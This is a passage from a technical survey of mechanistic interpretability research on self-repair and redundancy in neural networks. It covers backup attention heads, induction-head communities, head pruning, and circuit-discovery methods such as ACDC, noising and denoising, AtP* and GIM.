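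In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the outputs of neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. If two layers' outputs have the same length, a similarity of −0.2 means the second cancels a fifth of the first. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average. The pattern was strongest in the first two-thirds of each model, and most of the reversal came from the MLP layers.

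Training produces this pattern. In OLMo 7B, it was absent when training was 5% complete, had begun to appear by 21%, and then strengthened. It also varies with the text. In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 12.4 pairs of neighbouring layers opposed each other on a line break, compared with 7.6 on the word "sustainability". Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers reverse each other more on tokens whose meaning depends on context, such as digits, dates and punctuation.

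To check that the second layer responds to the first, they scaled the first layer's contribution up and down before it reached the second. The second layer's opposition grew and shrank almost in proportion. When they removed the contribution completely, the second layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing output, most strongly in early layers. This resembles the Hydra effect, although they caution that it may have a separate cause.

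The second layer cancels some of what the first one wrote and strengthens other parts. Patrawala and colleagues calculated how it responds to small changes in different directions. Among the directions that made up most of the first layer's output, many had a response close to −1, which cancels the change completely, while others had a response of about +0.5, which strengthens it. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes those that do not fit the context. For the token "202" at the end of "1,808,202", a layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only the one for "million".

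If layers work this way, a layer's immediate output is a poor guide to its final contribution, and ablating the layer also removes the need for the next layer's correction. The study compares directions in the running sum rather than effects on the answer, so it does not show how much self-repair this causes. This opposition between layers cannot be the main source of self-repair in the name circuit, because that circuit is in GPT-2, which is one of the two model families, along with Microsoft's Phi, whose neighbouring layers do not systematically oppose each other.

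### Why self-repair exists

Self-repair protects a model from a kind of damage that does not occur in normal use. Wang and colleagues suggested dropout as an explanation for the backup heads. Dropout disables random parts of a network at each training step, so training favours networks with more than one route to an answer. But McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a DeepMind model trained without dropout, and Pythia models, also trained without it, show self-repair too. Self-repair therefore does not require dropout, though dropout might still strengthen it.

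Dropout may reduce the opposition between neighbouring layers. Patrawala and colleagues note that GPT-2 and Phi-3 both have dropout in their designs, and suggest that this may be why neither model shows the opposition.

McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training might produce a "natural dropout". If an update occasionally broke a component, a network that could work without it would have an advantage during training, even if the spare capacity had no use afterwards. They had no direct evidence for this.

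Some self-repair may need no separate explanation because it is a side effect of something else. Renormalisation is a clear case, and copy suppression may be another, since it seems to be useful in the intact model. *Copy Suppression* reports that GPT-2 small is slightly overconfident, and that removing the direct effect of head 10.7 makes it underconfident by a typical measure.

That result is hard to reconcile with the paper's comparison of heads, in which head 10.7 lowers overconfidence while most others raise it, so the head's role in calibration is uncertain. The evidence that copy suppression improves predictions is better. The researchers sampled cases from general text where ablating the head did the most harm, and 80% of them were examples of copy suppression.

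Rushing and Nanda raise the possibility that some apparent repair is an accidental response to ablation, which can put a network into a state that no real input would produce. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tests a version of this idea in an image model by comparing real ablations with artificial disturbances of the same size and in the same place, but unrelated to what the removed block had computed. Compensation depended on the block's content rather than on the size of the disturbance. This is evidence against a purely accidental response in that model, though language models may differ.

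The structure of the training data is another possible explanation for self-repair. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) tracks how the Hydra effect and induction heads emerge as toy models train, and links both to hierarchical structure in the process that generates the data.

Rushing and Nanda's preferred explanation, which they call speculative, is that a transformer refines its prediction gradually, with each layer reducing the error that remains in the running sum. Several heads in different layers may be able to do the same job, such as copying a name. Normally the first of them does it and leaves a signal that the job is done. If a researcher ablates that head, the signal is missing, and a later head does the job instead.

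Some of their observations fit this account. Backup name movers copy names on other kinds of text, so they are not only backups. They begin to copy names in the name task when they receive the input that the name movers normally get. In GPT-2 medium, the researchers added the output of head 21.1 back into its own input, and its direct effect fell in proportion to the amount they added, as one would expect if the output also signals that the task is already done.

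Rushing and Nanda report, as an informal impression, that previous token heads and induction heads do not seem to benefit from self-repair. This fits the name circuit, where ablating the induction heads does much more damage than ablating the name movers. They suggest that some jobs are so basic that a model has dedicated heads for them, while others are too complex for several layers to repeat.

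## Functions spread over many components

For many jobs in a network, a large number of components each do part of the work on every input, so removing one of them changes little. A backup head, by contrast, contributes little until the main head fails.

A function can be spread over many components with or without redundancy. Suppose twenty heads each add 0.1 to a logit difference. Removing one lowers the difference by 0.1 and removing all twenty lowers it by 2, so the function is spread out, but no head can replace another. If the twenty heads instead feed a later component whose response levels off once ten of them are active, the network is redundant, and removing one head has no effect. If the effect of removing one head is too small to measure, a researcher has to remove several heads at once to tell the two networks apart.

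### Removing heads from a translation model

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, tested how many of its attention heads a trained transformer needs. Their main model translates English into French. Its encoder, which reads the English sentence, has 96 heads, 16 in each of 6 layers. They zeroed one encoder head at a time and scored the translations by BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The intact model scores 36.05. Only 8 of the 96 heads changed the score significantly when removed alone, and 4 of those 8 removals improved it. The largest drop was 0.53 points.

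These single effects are a poor guide to what happens when many heads are removed together. Across the 96 heads, the drops add up to about 2.6 BLEU and the improvements to about 5.1. If the effects were additive, no set of encoder heads could lower the score by more than 2.6, and removing all of them would raise it. But when Michel and colleagues removed 80% of the encoder heads, starting with those they estimated to matter least, the score fell by about 6, to around 30. The joint effect is clearly superadditive, though general disruption from so large an ablation may explain some of the excess.

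They also removed heads from across each model in steps of 10%. The translation model's performance barely fell until more than 20% of its heads were gone. For BERT, a language model adapted to judge whether one sentence follows from another, performance barely fell until more than 40% were gone. Performance then dropped sharply in both models. The researchers chose the order of removal by estimating how sensitive the model's loss was to a small change in the strength of each head's output. Ordering the heads by the effect of removing each one alone worked less well, perhaps because most of those effects were too small to separate from noise.

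Some parts of the translation model are less redundant than others. The decoder, which generates the French, uses a separate set of heads to attend to the English sentence, and removing more than 60% of these heads ruined the translations.

This redundancy develops during training. In a smaller German–English model, after one or two passes through the training data, the score fell in proportion to the share of heads removed. From the tenth pass on, the researchers could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85% to 90% of the score.

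Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization*, found a similar pattern in a model that summarises news articles. Apart from one head specially trained to copy words from the article, no head had a statistically significant effect on summary quality when removed alone. They also pruned 34 of 64 heads with almost no loss. However, they trained the model while pruning it, so the remaining heads could adapt. The result shows that a smaller network can do the task, but removing those 34 heads from the original without further training could still have done harm.

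### Deleting layers from an image network

Researchers had seen the same tolerance earlier in image recognition. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted individual layers or blocks from two kinds of network. In VGG, an older design, each layer's output replaces its input, and deleting any layer of a 15-layer VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance. In a residual network, each block of layers adds its output to a running sum, as transformer components do. Deleting one block from a 54-block residual network made no noticeable difference, except for a modest loss at the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution.

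Veit and colleagues explain this by counting paths. Information can pass through each block or skip it, so 54 blocks give 2⁵⁴ possible paths from input to output. Deleting a block removes half of them, whereas VGG has only one path to lose. Most paths are long, but the short ones matter most, because almost all of the training signal comes from paths through 5 to 17 blocks. If a researcher deletes d of n blocks, the share of paths of length x that survive is:

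C(n − d, x) / C(n, x)

Here C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x blocks from n. For paths through ten blocks, the formula gives a survival rate of about 10% after ten deletions and 0.5% after twenty. The results point in the same direction, as the researchers describe the damage as slight after ten deletions and severe after twenty. Even ten deletions did considerable damage, though, with an error rate of around 20%, compared with 6% for an intact network of this size.

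Each block takes the whole running sum as input, so the paths through a nonlinear block do not make separate contributions. The path count therefore does not show that the paths are separate copies of the same computation. *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (2016) instead interprets successive blocks as refining one shared estimate. Removing one block would then make the estimate slightly rougher, while removing many would leave it unfinished. Rushing and Nanda apply a similar idea to transformers in their preferred explanation of self-repair.

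Both interpretations fit the deletion results. Veit and colleagues also found that swapping pairs of blocks raised the error gradually, which would be surprising if every block performed a distinct step in a fixed order. Training with random blocks switched off made the network only slightly more resilient, so most of its tolerance of losing them did not depend on such training.

### Induction heads

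An induction head continues a repeated sequence. Suppose "Ada Quill" appears in a text and "Ada" appears again later. A previous-token head in an earlier layer has already stored at "Quill" that the word before it was "Ada". At the second "Ada", the induction head attends to "Quill" because the stored word matches, and it raises the logit of "Quill". Language models use this mechanism to copy patterns from earlier in the text, and they usually have several induction heads.

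Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied why there are several induction heads. They trained small transformers with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP layers. Each input contains two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. The model has to give that character's label. The labels change at random from one input to the next, so the model has to copy the answer from the input. Guessing between the two labels would give 50% accuracy, while the trained model reaches 99.99%.

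All eight heads in the second layer behave like induction heads to some degree, but none seems to matter much when removing one head at a time. Removing the strongest, head 3, lowers accuracy by only about 1%, and removing any of the other seven hardly changes it.

Singh and colleagues then removed every second-layer head except one. Head 3 alone reached about 98%, head 2 reached 75%, and head 5 reached 65%. The seven weaker heads together did about as well as head 3 alone.

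### Why keep only one component?

Removing one component measures its effect when all the others are present. Keeping only one measures its effect when all the others are absent. If N is the whole group, i is one member and v is the damage from an ablation, these two effects are:

effect with all others present = v(i)

effect with all others absent = v(N) − v(N without i)

The effect with all others absent is the conditional effect of i after a researcher has ablated the rest of the group. With eight heads, there are 128 combinations of the other seven in which a researcher could measure one head's effect, and these two are the extremes. The earlier made-up networks of three components, each with a logit difference of 2, show what the comparison can reveal, along with a fourth whose components simply add:

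| Network | Drop when one is removed | Logit difference when only one remains |
|---|---|---|
| Each adds a third | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Any one is enough | 0 | 2 |
| Any two are enough | 0 | 0 |
| All three are needed | 2 | 0 |

Removing a component and testing it alone give the same estimate of its contribution if the components' effects add. If removing a component does little harm but it performs well alone, it must share its job with others that can replace it. But when any two of three components are enough, both tests make every component look useless. A researcher can detect this by removing all three and adding them back one after another until the function returns.

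Singh and colleagues added heads back in order of strength and measured the loss, which falls as the model becomes more confident in the right answer. The loss fell with every added head, both when they started with head 3 and when they left it out, so the weaker heads do contribute. Accuracy barely reflects their contribution because a right answer counts the same however confident the model is. The paper calls the heads "additive" because each added head lowers the loss, not because their individual effects sum to the joint effect.

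Removing one head at a time also understates what the three previous token heads in the first layer do. Only one seemed important when Singh and colleagues tested them this way, but each was enough, without the other two, for at least one of the strongest induction heads to perform above chance.

Any one of the eight second-layer heads can learn the task when the other seven are switched off throughout training, but learning takes longer, so the extra heads may exist because they speed up training. Or later heads may form to correct the mistakes of earlier ones, though the evidence for this is mixed. On its own, head 3 gets 1,553 of 78,400 inputs wrong. Head 5 is right on 56% of those inputs, compared with its usual 65%, so inputs that are hard for head 3 tend to be hard for head 5 too. However, heads 1 and 5 almost never miscopy the two labels that head 3 miscopies most.

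Michel and colleagues had earlier reduced attention layers in their larger models to a single head, one layer at a time. For most layers of the translation model, the best single head was enough. The main exception was the last layer in which the decoder attends to the English sentence, where keeping only one head lowered the score by 13.56 BLEU points. In BERT, reducing any one layer caused no statistically significant loss. Because the other layers could still compensate, these results do not show that the remaining head could do its whole layer's work.

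### From five induction heads to a whole community

In the larger networks that *The Communication Map of a Transformer* examines, the clearest induction heads are only part of the mechanism. The study measures how closely the directions each head writes to in the residual stream match those that later heads read from. It links pairs that match unusually well and groups the linked heads into communities. The method uses only the model's weights and no information about what any head does. In GPT-2 small, one community of 30 heads contained all five of the clearest induction heads.

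To measure copying, the study gives each model 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 again. The model cannot predict the first block, but it can predict the second by copying from the first. Its copying ability is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second. In GPT-2 small, the two losses are 12.61 and 0.21. Mean-ablating the five induction heads raises the second loss to 7.65, and mean-ablating the whole community raises it to 11.76, so the repetition then hardly helps.

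The table shows how much of the copying ability each ablation destroys. The controls are the median results for five random sets with as many heads as the community. The layer-matched sets also have the same number of heads in each layer as the community. The size-matched sets contain only heads from outside the community.

| Model | Community size | Five induction heads | Rest of community | Whole community | Layer-matched control | Size-matched control |
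|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 3.6% | 102.0% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 | 63.7% | 100.5% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 25 | 60.0% | 92.1% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 41.3% | 96.9% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

Values above 100% mean the model did worse on the repeated block than on the first. In the last two models and GPT-2 large, one or two of the five induction heads lie outside the community.

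Removing dozens of heads could damage almost any ability, so the study compares the community with random sets of the same size in the same layers. In GPT-2 small and medium, removing these random sets destroys only 2% to 3% of copying, which rules out general damage as the explanation. In GPT-Neo, removing random sets destroys nearly as much copying as removing the community, so the study treats this model as a caveat rather than as evidence. In GPT-2 large, the community is a quarter of all heads, and removing it also badly damages the prediction of ordinary text, so some of its effect on copying is probably general damage.

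Pythia-2.8B has no clean control. Its community contains 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, including more than half of the heads in 17 layers. Those layers have too few other heads for a full layer-matched control, so 222 of the control's heads come from the community itself. Removing this control set destroys 90.5% of copying, but because of the overlap, the result is little evidence about heads outside the community. The size-matched control has no overlap, and removing it destroys only 2.9% of copying, so the model can still copy without 443 of its heads. But those heads are distributed differently across the layers, so the damage from removing the community could come partly from removing most of the heads in certain layers, rather than from removing these particular heads.

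GPT-2 medium provides the clearest example of a function that persists after its most obvious components are removed. Removing the five heads from the intact model reduces copying by only 4.7%, but removing them after the rest of the community has been removed reduces it by another 18.0%.

In GPT-2 small, how a researcher divides the community of components determines whether removing all the parts together appears to have a larger effect than the sum of removing each part separately. Head 4.11, a previous token head, feeds all five induction heads.

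| Heads removed from GPT-2 small | Copying destroyed |
|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 60.8% |
| Head 4.11 | 1.9% |
| Remaining 24 heads | 13.5% |
| Head 4.11 and the remaining 24 | 72.9% |
| Whole community | 94.7% |

Removing head 4.11 and removing the remaining 24 heads destroy a total of 15.4% of the ability when done separately, but removing all 25 together destroys 72.9%. This is the strongest sign of redundancy in the study, and a likely explanation is that some of the 24 can supply the same information as head 4.11. By contrast, the separate effects of removing the five induction heads and the other 25 add up to 133.7%, well above the joint effect, probably because some of the 25 provide input to the five. Some overlap is also unavoidable because an ablation can hardly destroy much more than 100% of an ability.

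Copying is spread even more widely across neurons. The study ranked GPT-2 small's neurons by how strongly their outputs match what the five induction heads read. Removing the top 100 reduced copying by 0.6%, the top 300 by 3.4%, and the top 1,000 by 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for matched random sets of 1,000. The damage grew faster than the number of neurons removed, even though each step added more weakly connected neurons.

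### Blocking one layer or four

A function can also span several layers. *Deneb-Vritra* studies this in Laya, a 28-layer model that chooses between answer options, each with a name and a description. When the researchers moved the names onto other options' descriptions in 320 questions, one version of Laya chose the option with the right name, rather than the one with the right description, 66.9% of the time.

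The model scores each option at a marker token in front of it. To find where an option's name enters the decision, the researchers stopped each marker from attending to its own option's name in chosen layers. Unlike ablating a head, this blocks only one path for information and leaves the head's other functions intact.

| Layers with the name blocked | Model follows the name | Drop in percentage points |
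|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | – |
| Layer 16 (the largest single-layer effect) | 25.7% | 41.2 |
| Layers 14 to 17 | 16.2% | 50.7 |
| Layers 16 to 19 | 15.0% | 51.9 |
| All 28 layers | 3.8% | 63.1 |

The larger effect of the four-layer windows is the paper's evidence that the layers read the name redundantly, but it would also appear if the layers' effects added. Layer 17 alone lowers the rate by at least 5 points, so the separate effects of layers 16 and 17 add up to at least 46.2 of the 50.7 points. Layers 14 and 15, with less than 5 points each, could easily supply the rest. The results therefore show that several layers read the name, but don't establish that they do so redundantly.

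The same function is much more spread out across heads. The researchers mean-ablated Laya's 448 heads one at a time, and the ten most influential accounted for only 29% of the summed effects in favour of the name. They then removed the top heads together and tested the model on 160 questions not used for the ranking. The intact model followed the name on 75.0% of these questions, compared with 70.6% without the top head, 66.9% without the top ten and 40.6% without the top forty. Removing forty random heads lowered the rate only to 70.0%.

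Removing the top forty heads also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 90.3% to 74.7%, so they do more than read names. Blocking the name in layers 14 to 17 left ordinary accuracy at 90.0%, partly because the descriptions still indicate the right answer when the names are in their proper places.

### How concentrated is each function?

The studies use different measures, but the effect of removing a small part can be compared with the effect of removing a larger set in the same network:

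| Function | Small part | Larger set | Small part's effect as a share of the larger set's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder attention in translation | The head with the largest single drop | 80% of encoder heads | About 9% |
| Copying in GPT-2 small | 5 induction heads | Community of 30 | 64% |
| Copying in GPT-2 medium | 5 induction heads | Community of 47 | 5% |
| Copying in Pythia-2.8B | 5 induction heads | Community of 443 | 43% |
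| Reading option names, by layer | Layer 16 | Layers 14 to 17 | 81% |
| Reading option names, by head | Top head | Top 40 heads | 13% |

The same ability can be concentrated in one model and spread out in another from the same family. Copying, for example, is concentrated in GPT-2 small and spread out in GPT-2 medium. Size alone doesn't explain this, because the five heads matter far more in Pythia-2.8B than in the smaller GPT-2 medium. How concentrated an ability looks also depends on the unit researchers test. Laya's reading of option names looks concentrated when they block layers and spread out when they remove heads, although blocking and removal are also different interventions.

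Many small contributions that add together can also produce a low share, so a low share alone is not evidence of redundancy. The evidence for redundancy in the translation model is that the joint loss is more than twice the sum of all the single losses. The share can also be high despite redundancy if the larger set leaves out the backups, as a set of only the name movers does.

A single measure of how widely a function is spread can mislead. In Singh and colleagues' small model, removing head 3 lowers accuracy by only about 1%, so the function looks widely spread. Yet the model keeps almost all of its accuracy when head 3 is the only head left.

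## Finding the components that single removals miss

Researchers who choose a circuit's components by the effect of removing each one alone can leave out components that others can replace. Wang and colleagues judged their circuit by three criteria that bear on this problem. Faithfulness means the circuit can do the task without the rest of the network, completeness means nothing relevant is missing, and minimality means nothing in the circuit is superfluous.

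### Faithful but incomplete

To measure faithfulness, a researcher ablates everything outside the circuit and compares the result with the whole model. Let G be the model, C the circuit, and D(X ‖ Y) the difference between the outputs of X and Y. The circuit is faithful if D(G ‖ C) is small. It is complete if it also responds to further ablations as the model does. For a set K of components inside the circuit, Chen and colleagues write the incompleteness as:

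incompleteness = D(C \ K ‖ G \ K)

C \ K is the circuit with K also ablated, and G \ K is the model with only K ablated. For a complete circuit, this difference is small for every choice of K. If K is empty, the formula measures faithfulness.

A circuit can pass the test for faithfulness and fail the one for completeness. In the earlier OR network, either A or B is enough for a logit difference of 3. Suppose a researcher proposes that the circuit consists of A alone:

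| Ablated set K | Logit difference of the circuit | Logit difference of the model | Incompleteness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The circuit reproduces the model's output perfectly, but it wrongly predicts that ablating A will destroy the behaviour. Adding B to the circuit removes the error.

A circuit of realistic size has too many subsets K to test them all, so many researchers instead remove the whole circuit from the model and check that the behaviour fails. In the OR network, this test shows that a circuit of A alone is incomplete, because the model still works without A. But the test can disagree with the original definition. If A and B form an AND gate, removing A destroys the behaviour, so a circuit of A alone passes the test even though it cannot do the task.

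Chen and colleagues worked out what each test requires of a circuit built from AND, OR and additive gates. The smallest faithful circuit needs all inputs of the AND and additive gates, but only one input of each OR gate. The smallest circuit that passes the removal test needs all inputs of the OR and additive gates, but only one input of each AND gate. A search for small, faithful circuits therefore tends to leave out the backup inputs of OR gates.

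### Why greedy pruning keeps one input of an OR gate

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC, which works backwards from the output and tests the connections between components rather than whole components. At each connection, ACDC replaces the signal with one from a corrupted prompt, a similar prompt on which the behaviour does not occur. It then measures how much further the predictions move from those of the intact model. If the change is below a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the connection permanently before testing the next. On the year task in GPT-2 small, it kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

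To test the algorithm on an OR gate, Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer transformer with two heads that each output 1. If x and y are the heads' outputs, the MLP layer computes:

output = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the output is 1 if at least one head is active and 0 if neither is. ACDC kept only one head. When it removes the first head it tests, the output stays at 1, so it discards that head. Removing the other head now reduces the output to 0, so ACDC keeps that head in the circuit. This second test measures the conditional effect of the kept head, but ACDC never goes back to measure that of the discarded head.

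They tried two other methods on the same network. A gradient-based ranking of heads, adapted from Michel and colleagues, kept neither head, because a small change to either has no effect on the output when both are active. Subnetwork probing trains a mask that switches parts on or off, and it rewards the mask for matching the model and penalizes it for keeping more parts. It kept one head, along with some parts that the gate doesn't need.

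Conmy and colleagues thought the OR problem had many easy fixes, but they were less sure which would help most in real language models.

### Noising and denoising

ACDC normally works by noising, which puts a corrupted signal into a clean run and measures what is lost. Denoising puts a clean signal into a corrupted run and measures what returns. In the earlier two-component networks, each with a logit difference of 2, the two experiments give these effects for component A:

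| Network | Noising A | Denoising A |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 2 |
| AND | 2 | 0 |

Denoising one component here amounts to keeping it and ablating the other, as Singh and colleagues did with their induction heads. Chen and colleagues conclude that noising can find every input of AND and additive gates, while denoising can find every input of OR and additive gates. How much of the remaining gate a search recovers depends on the method:

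| Search method | OR inputs found by noising | AND inputs found by denoising |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy pruning (ACDC) | One | One |
| Learned mask | One | One |
| Gradient estimate | None | None |

Their version of ACDC therefore combines the two, keeping a connection if its noising and denoising effects together exceed the threshold. They also sort connections by comparing the circuits that noising and denoising find separately. A connection that appears only in the noising circuit belongs to an AND gate, one that appears only in the denoising circuit belongs to an OR gate, and one that appears in both belongs to an additive gate. This adds little computation compared with testing combinations of connections.

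The sorted circuits look plausible on the indirect object task. Several induction heads feed an S-inhibition head through an OR gate, while the three name movers feed the output through an additive gate.

Chen and colleagues compared circuits of equal size on three tasks in GPT-2 small. Removing the combined circuit did more damage than removing the noising circuit, especially when they used gradient estimates, with which noising finds no OR inputs. The combined and noising circuits were about equally faithful, and circuits found by denoising alone were less faithful. Because combining the methods did not improve faithfulness over noising, they describe the benefit as largely theoretical so far.

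The combined search also gave more repeatable results. For indirect object circuits with 1,000 connections, two combined circuits from different random seeds differed on about 22 fewer connections than two noising circuits did with ACDC, and about 90 fewer with a learned mask. If noising keeps an arbitrary input to each OR gate, that would explain the difference. But the combined learned mask is an average of two separately trained masks, which would reduce random variation even in a network without OR gates.

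Sorting connections this way requires noising and denoising circuits of similar size. If the noising circuit is much larger, it contains additive connections that the denoising circuit lacks, and the method mislabels them as AND connections. The researchers assume that equal numbers of connections give the best match.

The scheme also has no gate for a network in which any two of three components are enough. Noising one component has no effect because two remain, and denoising one has no effect because one is too few. A greedy search in either direction discards the first component it tests and keeps the other two. If both searches test the components in the same order, combining their results does not recover the missing component.

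### The interaction term that separates them

For a single component, the gap between noising and denoising has an exact formula. Let Y(x, m) be the logit difference when the component has the output it produces on prompt m and the rest of the model runs on prompt x. Let a be the clean prompt and a′ the corrupted one. Then:

noising effect = Y(a, a) − Y(a, a′)

denoising effect = Y(a′, a) − Y(a′, a′)

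Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

noising − denoising = Y(a, a) − Y(a, a′) − Y(a′, a) + Y(a′, a′) = INT

Vaidyanathan and colleagues identify this difference as the interaction between the component and everything that bypasses it, which they relate to curvature. The noising effect therefore equals the denoising effect plus an interaction term. In the table of two-component networks, INT is 0 for the additive network, −2 for OR and +2 for AND. Noising understates a component that the rest of the model can replace, while denoising understates one that needs the rest of the model to work.

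How much this matters in practice depends on the task, the model and the corrupted prompts. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each head twice, as described earlier, they were comparing noising with denoising. The rank correlation varied widely:

| Task and corrupted prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, one word changed | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
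| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Indirect object, three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object, three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Year task | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The two methods produce almost the same ranking for subject–verb agreement, but very different rankings for the indirect object task in GPT-2 medium.

In GPT-2 small, the denoising and noising rankings miss different heads of the known circuit. Name mover 9.9 ranks 1st by denoising but 12th by noising, because an interaction of −2.281 cancels most of its denoising effect. The four backups that behave like name movers rank 4th to 12th by denoising, but 15th to 128th by noising.

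Denoising instead misses eight of the nine heads that detect the repeated name, ranking only one in the top 26, the size of the circuit. Noising ranks all nine there. Restoring one of these heads in a run with three unrelated names has little effect because the heads that would use its signal are still processing the corrupted prompt.

Corrupted prompts that only swap the two names can avoid most of the interaction, but they don't test the heads that detect repetition, because a name still occurs twice. When noising uses these prompts, all four induction heads fall out of the top 26, including head 5.5, which ranks second when the corrupted prompts have three unrelated names.

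### Why gradient estimates fail

Noising and denoising both require a separate run of the model for each component, which is expensive when the components are neurons. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test, according to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*. They study a shortcut called attribution patching, which estimates the effect of noising every component at once:

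estimated effect = (corrupted value − clean value) · gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when a component's value changes slightly. Using it to estimate every component's effect takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which works back from the output to the input. The estimate is accurate if the output changes in a straight line as the component goes from its clean value to its corrupted one. Kramár and colleagues found two common situations where the estimate is far too small.

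One error in the gradient estimate comes from saturated attention. A head converts its attention scores into weights between 0 and 1 with the softmax function, which is nearly flat when a weight is close to 1. Suppose a score of 6 gives a token a weight of 0.998, and the corrupted prompt would reduce the score to −2 and the weight to 0.12. The gradient at the clean score predicts a fall of only 0.02, while the true fall is 0.88. Calculating the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the later steps corrects this error. Doing so for all heads takes less compute than two extra runs.

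The other situation arises when direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, as they do under self-repair. Suppose a component directly contributes 1.0 and later layers offset 0.9 of it, so its true total effect is 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the offset by 10%, as 0.99, the estimated total effect is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

The correction, called GradDrop, blocks the gradient through one layer at a time. This amounts to holding the layer's output at its clean value, so the layer cannot offset anything. For a model with L layers, the score is:

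score = (1 / (L − 1)) · sum over all layers of |estimate with that layer blocked|

Suppose the example has twelve layers and a single one does all the offsetting. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.0, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01. The score is 1.1 / 11 = 0.1 instead of 0.01. GradDrop needs one backward pass per layer, or about half as many if the researcher reuses intermediate results.

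Attribution patching with both corrections is called AtP\*. In Pythia-12B, the attention correction accounted for most of the improvement among attention components. GradDrop corrected the estimates for a few neurons whose effects had been badly underestimated. Two of the three most striking had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, which fits the explanation that direct and indirect effects cancel. The third had no direct effect, so its indirect effects must have cancelled each other. GradDrop helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, since effects that cancel on one prompt often do not on another.

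The AtP\* paper also describes a check for components that the method still misses. A researcher noises random subsets of the low-ranked components and compares the effects of subsets that contain a given component with the effects of those that do not. The researcher can use the difference to calculate an upper limit on the component's single effect. But the check assumes that effects roughly add, and it limits only the single effect, so a backup component could appear unimportant and still matter after another component fails.

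AtP\* has the same limit because it estimates the effects of changing one component at a time, using less compute than measuring them directly. Even a perfect estimate would give each input of an OR gate a score of zero.

### Estimating joint effects with gradients

In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) change the gradient so that it estimates the effect of changing several interacting parts together. Their method, GIM, mainly addresses a form of self-repair inside a single attention head. Suppose a head gives three tokens weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the tokens have values of 1, 1 and 0, so the head outputs 1. If a researcher removes the first token's attention score, the softmax shifts its weight to the second token, which has the same value, and the output is still 1. Removing both scores reduces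 the output to 0.

The gradient shows the same blindness. Let sⱼ be the weight on token j, and gⱼ the rate at which the model's output changes with that weight. The gradient for the token's attention score is:

gradient for score j = sⱼ · sum over the other tokens k of sₖ · (gⱼ − gₖ)

If two tokens carry the same information, gⱼ − gₖ is zero for that pair. If all other tokens have tiny weights, their terms are also tiny, so the gradient is nearly zero even when the model depends heavily on the two tokens together.

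GIM recalculates the softmax during the backward pass with a higher temperature, which makes the weights more even. With weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 and the same values as before, the first token's gradient is about 0.005. A temperature of 2 changes the weights to about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.07. The gradient becomes about six times as large, or three times if it is also divided by the temperature.

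GIM also holds the normalising factor fixed, so that renormalisation can't hide a component's effect. It also corrects for double counting, which can happen when a query and a key depend on the same input. Suppose the input is 3, the query is 4 times the input, and the key is 5 times the input. Their product is 12 × 15 = 180, so setting the input to zero removes 180. The gradient estimate is 360, because it counts the change once through the query and once through the key. GIM halves this estimate to 180, which matches the effect of removing the input.

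Edin and colleagues found attention self-repair on every input they examined, with an average of 65 to 1,200 cases per input, depending on the model and dataset. These counts also depend on the thresholds they chose for counting cases. In these cases, removing the two largest attention scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone, and the modified gradient predicted the joint effect better than the ordinary gradient did.

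On a benchmark of circuit searches in four language models, GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the next best method tested on every task. The score measures faithfulness, and a faithful circuit can omit backups, so a high score does not show that GIM finds them. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, exact noising of one connection at a time scored slightly higher than GIM (2.30 compared with 2.24).

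The softmax change may also contribute less than the other two. In a separate test, the researchers used GIM to find the most important words in a text and measured how far the prediction fell without them. With a small Gemma model answering yes-or-no questions, the full method scored 0.59. It scored 0.53 without the softmax change, 0.37 without the fixed normalisation and 0.09 without the halving.

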